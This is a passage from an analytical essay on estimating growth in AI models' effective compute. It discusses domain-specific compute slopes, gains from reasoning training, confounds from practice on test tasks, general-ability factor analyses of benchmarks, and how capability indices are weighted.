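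This supports the part of the common claim that had the least evidence. If better training recipes add almost nothing to recall, effective compute on an index of obscure facts grows only about as fast as physical compute, which is roughly fivefold a year at the frontier, compared with the 26-fold a year implied by the general index.

But Li held the number of parameters fixed, not the amount of compute, so the result doesn't show how recall has changed at a given amount of compute. Newer small models are usually trained on far more text than older ones were, so their compute rose while their recall barely changed. However, many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that recall in these models depends more on total parameters (R² = 0.67) than on active ones (0.41), while training compute depends mainly on the active ones. A developer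 can therefore increase a model's capacity for facts with little extra training compute, which counts as algorithmic progress even if each parameter stores no more than before. Nobody has worked out the net effect of these two trends.

For recall, k also depends on how developers divide compute between parameters and text. In Llama 2, a model trained with ten times the compute had ten times the parameters. If developers instead increase parameters and text in equal proportion, ten times the compute gives only about 3.2 times the parameters, and k would be half as large if the additional text contributed nothing to recall.

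Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This strengthens the link between accuracy and model size, so the pattern may look more regular than it is.

### Slopes for separate skills

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, separated skills statistically instead of assigning each benchmark to a domain. Using eight benchmarks and 77 base models from 21 families, they extracted three components: general ability, reasoning (mainly mathematics and code) and programming. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with R² above 0.9. The other two components mostly did as well. For a model m in family f, their equation is

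S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

where S lists the model's three component scores and C is its training compute. θ contains three slopes, so it does the work of k, and ν does the work of the intercept b. Both carry the subscript f because families differ. There is no reason to expect StarCoder, a family trained on code, to gain programming skill from compute at the same rate as LLaMA. A k for "programming" is really a k for programming under one recipe.

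The same approach can also estimate k for agentic tasks, on which small models score too close to zero to show a slope. Ruan and colleagues modelled the log-odds of success on such a task as a weighted sum of the components, β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃, plus a constant. Substituting the first equation gives a compute slope of β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃, and every θ can be estimated from simpler benchmarks. They fitted the weights to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agentic tasks. Programming mattered most. Developers have since trained models directly on agentic work, which could raise agentic scores without raising the components. Weights from 2024 would then give the wrong slope.

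### The compute value of reasoning training

A compute slope can also be used to express a single improvement as an equivalent increase in compute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg did this for the first reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they treated as GPT-4o with reasoning training added. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pre-training compute in OpenAI's GPT series, used it to find the compute needed to reach o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain.

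The gain from reasoning training was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME), estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times and centred on about 10. One estimate is that reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

The gain depended heavily on the benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Results also varied between mathematics benchmarks, with a larger gain on Mock AIME than on MATH for OpenAI's models but a smaller one for Anthropic's. Reasoning models barely improved on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken, so the gain on both was close to 1. There was essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that had suitable pairs of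 scores.

When gains differ this much between domains, the weights can change the overall estimate severalfold. Suppose a hypothetical index averages gains in log compute across two domains, and that reasoning training is equivalent to 40 times the compute in competition mathematics but gives no gain in identifying where photographs were taken. If mathematics has a quarter of the weight, the overall gain is equivalent to 40^0.25, or about 2.5, times the compute. If mathematics has three quarters of the weight, the gain is about 16 times.

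Checkable answers probably explain part of the contrast, although reasoning models also did better on VPCT, the visual physics test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks generally favour tasks with checkable answers, so a typical set probably overstates how much reasoning training helps across all the work people do.

Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with and without extended thinking and attributed about half of the gain, on a log scale, to training and half to extended thinking. A tenfold gain would then combine a factor of about 3 from training with another factor of about 3 from extended thinking. Training compute does not include the compute used for extended thinking, which multiplied the model's output by 10 to 20.

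Another weakness of the estimates is that outsiders don't know which base models OpenAI and Anthropic started from. The fitted curve also pools GPT models with different training recipes, which makes the slope too steep and the estimated gain from reasoning too small.

The evidence is even thinner for k among reasoning models. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that o1 improved on o1-preview, and o3 on o1, by about one standard deviation of human ability in both competitive programming and competition mathematics. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and the post's guess for the earlier step is similar. These figures would mean that compute helps about equally in the two domains, unlike in Llama 2, but they cover only three models and include that guess.

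The post also compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on human exams. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE and 1.4 on the verbal part. These differences can't show whether k varies, because the post assumes the same increase in effective compute for every exam, but the increase may differ between exams.

Measuring text prediction instead of benchmark scores still leaves estimates dependent on the mix of domains, because any collection of text has its own mix. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures each algorithmic change by how much compute it saves a small model in reaching the same prediction error on a collection of web pages. When Roberts and colleagues tried three collections of text, the error on two sets of web text closely followed results on knowledge questions and the error on a set of code followed results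 on programming, but none of the three reflected both.

### Giving old and new models the same preparation

Some of the gain from a new training recipe may come from practice at the kind of task in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, since a model can practise multiple-choice questions without seeing the ones in the test. Developers may add question-and-answer data to pre-training, or choose data by checking what raises benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct method, which trains a classifier to find documents that resemble benchmark questions and keeps the best-matching 10% of the text.

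Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, from before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices. They fitted

accuracy = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. At the rate Llama 2 gained from compute (24 points on MMLU and 42 on GSM8K for a tenfold increase), those leads are worth roughly 2 and 2.8 times the compute.

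They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared. One version of the analysis estimated the remaining lead at −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2, so a real difference of several points on GSM8K remains possible. Fine-tuning only the older models made them outscore their original versions by about as much as the newer models had.

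A change of format had the same effect on MMLU without any fine-tuning. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the answers, instead of asking it to choose a letter, the newer models' lead was no longer significant. The newer models were better at multiple choice but not clearly more knowledgeable. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also suggests that format matters. During one training run, the model became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 steps, at ordinary multiple choice after 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice only after 868,000, about twelve times as many steps as sentence completion took.

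The definition of effective compute includes training data in the recipe, so practice at the test task counts as algorithmic progress on that benchmark, but it is misleading as a measure of general progress. An older model could catch up through brief fine-tuning, which takes very little compute compared with its original training, whereas the growth rate suggests that it would need two or three times the original compute. After adjustment for this practice, the improvement since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of compute was only a sixth as large. Ruan and colleagues found that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think practice at test tasks may be the main reason.

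Practice changes the compute slope k as well as g. The older Pythia models score no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K at any size, so k measured on Pythia would be zero and the growth estimate, exp(g/k), would be infinite. After all three families receive the same fine-tuning, Pythia improves with compute along nearly the same line as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, whose pre-training included question-and-answer data. A benchmark in an unfamiliar format can therefore imply very fast growth only because the reference family never learned the format.

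The adjustment eliminated the lead on GPQA but cut the lead on MMLU-Pro by only 19% and the lead on MATH Level 5 by only 33%. The fine-tuning questions may have been a poor match for those two tests. For example, most of them had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. Reducing MMLU-Pro to four options lowered the remaining lead from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. There was no similar check for MATH, so some of the progress on harder mathematics may be real.

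Equal scores at equal compute can also hide an improvement. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B for a similar amount of compute, even though it used that compute to train a small model on 15 trillion tokens of text. Standard scaling laws predict that such an uneven balance between model size and training data will do worse.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, object that the results of this kind of test depend on the fine-tuning material. When they fine-tuned one small model on different sets of reasoning examples, its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They train the model on that question with reinforcement learning, then on the benchmark's own questions, where they reward answers that match the majority of the model's attempts.

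Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had originally beaten the base model by an average of 27 points, and nearly all of that gap disappeared. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept its advantage. To check for overfitting, they trained models on half of the MATH questions and tested them on the other half, where the models did almost equally well.

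They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. This slightly overstates the result, because the preparation they gave the models was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The experiment shows that the base model could acquire the skill with little training, not that it already had it. That distinction matters less for effective compute, because if brief practice closes the gap, a large compute multiple overstates the difference between the recipes. Their reasoning experiments used small models, mainly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The method also requires updating a model's weights, so outside researchers generally can't repeat it on the closed models that set the frontier.

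## Whether a single general ability makes the mix irrelevant

Compute and better training help some domains more than others, but this would matter little if most benchmarks measured the same thing. There is good evidence that they overlap heavily. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the ECI, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96, partly because the ECI is calculated from those same benchmarks.

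If a single ability, C, fully determined every score, the mix would affect neither growth rates nor rankings. Each benchmark's score would rise with C, so a new model that tied with an older one on one benchmark would have the same C and tie with it on all the others. Its effective compute would therefore be the same on every benchmark, however the benchmarks were scaled.

Rough estimates of the extra compute that the Llama 2 recipe would have needed to match GPT-4 ranged from 7 times on MMLU to 29 times on HumanEval. If a single ability determined performance on every benchmark, the figure should be the same on all of them.

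### One large component and a smaller one

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies it to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its main benchmarks all had similar positive weights, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works much like a general capability score.

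Ho and colleagues say the two components together explain most of the variance, but the second was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It has positive weights for agentic tests such as OSWorld and The Agent Company, a set of simulated office tasks, and negative weights for video questions, the visual physics test VPCT and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

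Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled in each one using the five most similar models. This probably made the first component look stronger, because a filled-in score reflects what similar models can do and misses anything the model itself is unusually good at.

Studies with more complete data found a larger first component or factor:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models.
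- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations (one model can appear at several reasoning settings).
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% across five benchmarks and 19 models.

Even these shares leave room for large differences in effective compute. Suppose models are spread evenly, on a log scale, over a millionfold range of effective compute, and a benchmark's scores rise linearly with log compute. If the common ability explains 90% of the variance in scores, estimates of a model's effective compute from that benchmark will typically be off by a factor of about 4. If it explains 75%, they will typically be off by a factor of 10. These errors average out over many models if they are random, but not if a whole domain moves ahead, as competition mathematics did when reasoning training arrived.

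The share also depends on how researchers scale the scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 BBH tasks and found that a dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. After a transformation that allows for guessing and for the S-shape of scores, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. In Zhu's data, a similar log-odds transformation instead raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 91.8%. The studies used different data and methods, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat any one percentage as a fixed property of AI models.

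Zhu also tested whether further factors contain useful information by predicting each benchmark from the others. For four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance between models, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain was statistically clear with linear prediction methods but reversed with tree-based methods, which were less accurate overall. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, even though a standard test for the number of factors supported only one factor.

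Krakauer reports apparent trade-offs between skills, but these are weaker evidence. After he removed the first component, the remaining correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24. An average of about −0.25 would be expected even without real trade-offs, because when five benchmarks have nearly the same weight, a model that scores above its general level on some must score below it on others.

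Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent one developers could speed up progress in one domain without speeding up the rest. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

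### Four axes instead of one

The four-axis version of the ECI, from September 2026, gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Its formula for an expected score is

c + (1 − c) σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

where c is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and the λs are positive numbers for how much the benchmark draws on each ability. The names of the axes come from the benchmarks that depend most purely on them.

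| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology tests, GPQA science subsets, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar older tests |

The fit puts FrontierMath on the same axis as tests of scientific knowledge, so it doesn't separate mathematics from knowledge. People who say that an index heavy in mathematics implies faster growth are usually contrasting the two.

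Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and many combinations of abilities and λs explain them equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes, so the developers had to add two assumptions. The data include groups of people as well as models, and the first assumption is that human experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis. The second is that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last, and by more when the releases are further apart in time. With both assumptions, all the runs produced the same axes. A version with three axes still produced two different solutions.

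The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than a single-axis model did. The total log probability it gave to those scores was higher by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33, and the extra assumptions account for only about 107 of that. But part of the advantage comes from including people, who find ARC-AGI easy and GPQA hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single axis can't represent both patterns, so the comparison doesn't show how much four axes improve predictions for AI models alone.

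Four of the ten final runs settled on a second solution, with the same axes and an equally good fit. It placed the human groups and 18 AI models differently on the agentic axis, with nine small models from 2023 and 2024 moving down and nine models from 2022 and 2023 moving up. The results for frontier models stayed the same. But estimating the compute slope, k, requires small models as well as large ones, and estimating a long-run time slope, g, requires older models, so the two solutions could imply different growth rates.

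The slopes of the four axes aren't directly comparable either. Like the ECI, each axis has its own arbitrary unit, so a gain of two points a year in agentic ability and one in scientific knowledge doesn't mean that agentic ability is improving twice as fast. Dividing each slope by the axis's slope against compute would cancel the units, but the index contains no compute data. The assumption that new releases improve can also create part of the trend when scores are scarce. No frontier model has scores on the tests that define the legacy axis, so the recent trend on that axis comes from this assumption.

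### Fixed scales for 18 abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) measures ability in units that don't depend on which models are in the data. Its system, ADeLe, rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 dimensions of difficulty, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and the amount of work required. GPT-4o assigns the ratings, which run from 0 to 5 or more, using written descriptions of each level. A model's ability on one dimension is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions that are no harder on any other dimension than on that one.

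Measuring a single general ability removes some of the hidden weighting in ordinary averages. Llama 3.1-405B answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

Across 21 models, record ADeLe scores have risen roughly linearly over time in nearly all ten groups of dimensions, with no sign of a plateau. The data include no Claude models. They also include no questions rated above 5, so scores for the strongest models are partly extrapolated.

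The levels mean different things on different scales. On the scale for amount of work, each level is roughly a tenfold increase in the time a competent person would need, while on the scales for academic knowledge, one level is the step from high school to undergraduate study. A steeper line on one scale than on another is therefore not evidence of faster growth in effective compute.

The paper comes close to providing the missing compute slopes, because it tested five LLaMA models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Knowledge scores were high for very large models and lower for small or distilled ones, while reasoning models, some with only 7 billion parameters, did better on logic and quantitative problems. But the paper relates ability only to parameter count, and a compute slope would also have to account for the amount of data used to train each model.

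### Close agreement, different growth rates

In the invented example below, two benchmarks agree almost perfectly. The first three models share a training recipe, and the last three are the best models of successive years.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference family, 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 10 |
| Reference family, 10^23 FLOP | 20 | 20 |
| Reference family, 10^24 FLOP | 30 | 30 |
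| Frontier, first year | 35 | 35 |
| Frontier, second year | 45 | 50 |
| Frontier, third year | 55 | 65 |

The six models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, so the rank correlation is 1. The linear correlation, which also reflects the distances between scores, is 0.99. In the reference family, ten times the compute adds 10 points on either benchmark. The frontier rises by 10 points a year on A and 15 on B, which implies that effective compute grows 10-fold a year according to A and 10^1.5, or about 32-fold, according to B.

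Different units alone could not cause this, because units cancel in g/k. A linear correlation of exactly 1 across all six models would guarantee equal rates, but a rank correlation of 1 would not. In this example, a linear correlation of 0.99 is compatible with a threefold difference in rates.

MMLU and MATH may be a real case of benchmarks that improve at different rates even though their scores are correlated. Krakauer found that scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. But models that scored well for their time on one tended to do so on the other. After he removed the time trends, MMLU had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.79 with each of the other four benchmarks, including MATH.

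Llama 2's results can be used to convert those slopes roughly into compute growth. Ten times the compute added about 24 points on MMLU, so 9 points a year implies 2.4-fold yearly growth. On MATH, the same increase added 1.81 in log-odds, or at most 42 points (from 29% to 71%), so 34 points a year implies at least 6-fold growth. The two domains aren't cleanly comparable, because the best models were already close to the top of MMLU, which flattened its trend, and the slopes cover major releases in general, not only the frontier. Still, benchmarks whose scores correlate well across models can give quite different growth rates.

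In the price index from Zhu's other study, removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the estimated rise in average capability, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. But it cut the estimated price difference between models one standard deviation apart by about half, so the estimated fall in prices was smaller. The equivalent in an effective-compute estimate would be a similar g with a very different k.

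### How shared progress inflates correlations

Two benchmarks can also correlate strongly just because newer models do better on both. Suppose scores on two benchmarks rise by 10 points a year, and each model's scores deviate from the trend by about 5 points, independently on each benchmark. The correlation is 0.84 among models released evenly over four years, but 0.25 among models from a single year. Tripling both the slope and the deviations on one benchmark changes neither figure, so the correlation can't show which benchmark is rising faster.

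Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Its Fiction.liveBench data cover only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* says that a wide range of models helps explain some high correlations for time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ.

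Three studies measured how much agreement remains after an adjustment for release date or model size.

| Study | Measure | Adjustment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | First component's share of variance | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | First factor's share of common variance | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Average rank correlation | Number of parameters | 0.64 | 0.48 |

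Zhu's 14.9-point drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. Substantial agreement remained in all three studies after the adjustment, so the general factor is more than a side effect of newer or larger models doing better at everything.

However, removing each benchmark's time trend also removes its g, which is what matters for growth rates. Krakauer and Zhu also rescale every benchmark to the same spread before looking for common factors, which by itself hides whether its scores rose by 9 points a year or by 34. Something similar applies to model size and k. The BBH tasks in Kearns's data correlate well on average, but they improve with size at different rates. Size explained 52% of the variation in scores on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

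The evidence for a general ability supports broad rankings. Models released years apart will usually rank in the same order on any wide selection of benchmarks, though the order of close rivals can depend on the weights, as it did when Sha and Zhao randomly reweighted a leaderboard. But the mix would be irrelevant to the growth rate only if g/k were the same in every domain. Correlations and factor shares can't show that, and neither can Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software, because they are built in a way that makes them rise at the same general pace.

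## Whether any choice of weights is non-arbitrary

If g/k differs between domains, calculating a single growth rate requires deciding how much each domain counts. Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that AI capability has no proper scale, so no set of weights could make its growth measurable.

### Scales without equal steps

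On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in whatever they measure. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, for example, is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. Researchers can tell which of two models is better from their order alone, but they need an interval scale to tell whether AI progress is speeding up, because they have to compare the sizes of different gains.

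Lewis argues that current measures rank AI models fairly reliably, but that equal differences in score don't represent equal differences in capability. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first student 50% better. Treating METR's time horizons as amounts of capability leads to a similar absurdity. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719, so the gain of 426 minutes between them would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

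Taking the logarithm of the horizon makes that step look ordinary. Lewis's reason for doing so is that the time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would show up as exponential growth in task length. But this is a judgement about which interpretation is more plausible, since the scores fit both equally well.

The ECI takes its intervals from the S-shaped curve in its formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. The fit assumes that every benchmark follows this curve, apart from a shift or a stretch. Lewis points out that without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. A stricter model, in which all benchmarks have the same slope, would give units with a definite meaning, but that meaning would be the log-odds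 of answering benchmark questions correctly. It would still be unknown how those log-odds relate to skill at mathematics or programming outside the test.

The argument also casts some doubt on the acceleration that Epoch AI found. In the ECI's fit, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Lewis suggests that the index may have shifted towards measuring those strengths and so exaggerated the newer models' progress. Similarly, roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks in METR's suite come from a separate set of very short ones, and progress appears to speed up at about the point where models have mastered that set.

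Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would produce the same pattern if the fit handled the steeper benchmarks correctly. Still, if the ECI and the time horizon share a flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be.

### What matching compute solves

On a single benchmark, and within the range of the reference models, comparing the compute needed to reach the same score avoids the problem, because equal scores stay equal under any rescaling that keeps scores in order. Lewis accepts that effective compute allows meaningful ratios of efficiency, but correctly adds that ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable. Growth of 26 times a year therefore doesn't measure how much better the models are.

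The spacing of scores matters again when benchmarks are averaged, because an average trades gains on one scale against losses on another. Suppose a reference model scores 60% in mathematics and 60% in factual knowledge, while a newer model scores 80% and 40%. Their averages tie, so the two have the same effective compute. Squaring the mathematics scores keeps every model in the same order on that test but breaks the tie, giving the reference model an average of 48% and the newer model 52%. Lewis sees no canonical answer to how heavily mathematics should count against verbal ability.

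A defensible rule for choosing weights should therefore meet three demands:

- Splitting a benchmark in two should leave the growth rate unchanged.
- Rescaling a benchmark's scores, while keeping the models in order, should also leave it unchanged.
- The growth rate should survive the retirement of benchmarks. When a harder test replaces a saturated one, the swap alone should not look like faster or slower progress.

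A rule could meet all three and still be pointless, so the weights should also follow from a question that someone can state.

The first two demands are easier to meet than they look. With compute matched separately in each domain, the average of log growth rates that settled the units in the two-domain index works for any number of domains:

ln G = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

G is the overall yearly growth in effective compute, each r is the log growth rate in one domain, and the weights add up to 1. Splitting a mathematics test in two doesn't change the result, provided the halves together have the original's weight. But the formula doesn't determine the weights or how to continue the series when the tests change.

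### Weights that an index's makers choose

Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. Version 5, from October 2026, gives each of four categories a quarter of the total (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

| Category | Weight | Tests and their share of the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 25% | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) 15%, AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) 5%, GDP.pdf (long documents) 5% |
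| Coding | 25% | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt (research-level physics) 10% |
| General | 25% | AA-Omniscience (factual recall) 15%, HLE-Diamond (a version of Humanity's Last Exam) 10% |

Factual knowledge makes up a fairly small share of the index. AA-Omniscience contributes 10% for correct answers and 5% for not making up wrong ones, and half of the HLE-Diamond questions test knowledge. Mathematics has no category of its own, and Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning and speech separately. The index therefore can't show how a heavy weight on mathematics or perception would change a growth rate.

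Fixed category weights solve the splitting problem. If Artificial Analysis divided Terminal-Bench into two tests, it could give each 5%, and coding would still make up a quarter of the index.

Rescaling changes the result. Most of the components are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The test has a weight of 15%, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the 100-point index. If the divisor were 1,000, the same gain would add 1.5 points, as if the test's weight had doubled. Artificial Analysis says it may update these constants as models improve.

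The index is weakest in how it handles the retirement of tests. In June 2026, version 4.1 gave its largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By version 5, the index had dropped GDPval-AA and other tests that made up a further 34% of the June weights, and it used new versions of most of the tests it kept. VentureBeat reported that an earlier overhaul had removed the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the competition problems of AIME 2025 and the programming test LiveCodeBench. Scores from different versions therefore don't form a single series unless someone runs the same models on both.

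Artificial Analysis offers its index as a general summary for comparing models. Giving each of the four parts a quarter of the weight is simple and open to inspection, but the index's stated purpose doesn't justify counting coding exactly as much as science.

### Weights from a statistical fit

Epoch AI sets the weights with a statistical fit. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic does the same, using internal as well as public benchmarks.

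This approach handles the retirement of benchmarks best, because models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two. It does poorly on splitting and rescaling because its weights are hidden.

A fit finds the single number that best accounts for the scores in a collection of benchmarks, so the result depends on who assembled the collection and why. This replaces an arbitrary choice of weights with a choice of benchmarks, which is harder to notice. Epoch AI and Anthropic could use identical formulas and still get different weights, because only Anthropic's collection includes its internal tests.

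### Weights from the work people do

Artificial Analysis bases the weights in its *Engineering Index* on a description of real jobs. The company starts from common tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, selects benchmarks that represent this work, and weights capabilities by how often they appear. The index gives 30% to engineering knowledge, 20% each to science and reasoning, and 15% each to agentic coding and agentic knowledge work.

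Weights of this kind differ a lot between professions. In the indices that Artificial Analysis publishes for other fields, the two tests of agentic office work make up 65% of the Strategy & Ops Index but only 30% of the Legal Index. If effective compute grew 30-fold a year on those two tests and 5-fold on everything else, averaging log growth rates with each index's weights would give annual growth of about 16-fold for strategy and operations and 9-fold for law. Both figures would be correct because they describe growth on different work.

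The weights are assigned to capabilities rather than tests, so they can stay the same when a test is split or replaced, provided someone links the old test's scores to the new one's. But the published indices average scores rather than log compute, so the indices still depend on how each test is scaled.

Frequency is also an imperfect measure of a capability's importance. A skill that engineers use for a minute in every task could get more weight than one that takes them a full day each month. The benchmarks may also not closely match the work they represent. AutomationBench-AA supplies the Legal Index's score for agentic tool use, but it covers finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support. It has a weight of only 5%, so the mismatch has little effect on the index.

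### Weights from spending, and the example of price indices

Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they measure inflation. Bread and phones have no common unit, so an agency averages their proportional price changes and weights each by its share of household spending. If s is a product's share in the first year, and p₀ and p₁ are its prices in the first and second years, the index for the second year is

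P = Σ s × (p₁/p₀)

Quoting bread by the kilogram instead of the loaf changes both prices in the same proportion, so the change cancels out. Splitting phones into two categories also splits the spending on them, so their total weight stays the same.

An index of effective compute could work the same way. The r's in the formula for ln G would replace the price changes, and each domain's weight would be its share of spending on AI. The index would then measure how fast effective compute is growing in the work people pay for AI to do.

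Spending shares change over time, however. An agency can keep the shares of a base year, which gives a fixed-weight index. Or it can update the shares each year, calculate the change over that year alone, and multiply the yearly changes together, which gives a chained index. The table uses the invented rates from earlier, about 55 times a year for mathematics and 4.5 for knowledge. Mathematics is assumed to make up a quarter of spending in the first year and three quarters in the second.

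| Weights | Growth in first year | Growth in second year | Growth over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at first-year shares | 8× | 8× | 70× |
| Chained | 8× | 29× | 245× |
| Fixed at second-year shares | 29× | 29× | 854× |

Fixed weights describe one unchanging mix of work, which becomes less relevant as people find new uses for AI. Chained weights stay current and provide a way to retire benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, for example, could score the same models on versions 4.1 and 5, measure growth with the old version up to the changeover and the new one after it, and join the two series. But a chained index depends on the path the shares took, so it may not return to its original value even if every price and share does.

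#### Gains in different things

Vladimir Nesov questions whether yearly gains should be multiplied together. If a farm's apple harvest grows tenfold one year, its orange harvest tenfold the next and its pear harvest tenfold the year after, its total harvest of the three fruits has grown tenfold, not 1,000-fold.

A chained index with the correct shares shows the harvest growing 4-fold, then 1.75-fold, then 1.43-fold, which correctly multiplies to 10. It gives 1,000 only if it puts each year's entire weight on the fruit that improved that year. AI indices risk a milder version of this error because their makers keep replacing saturated tests with ones on which leading models are still improving.

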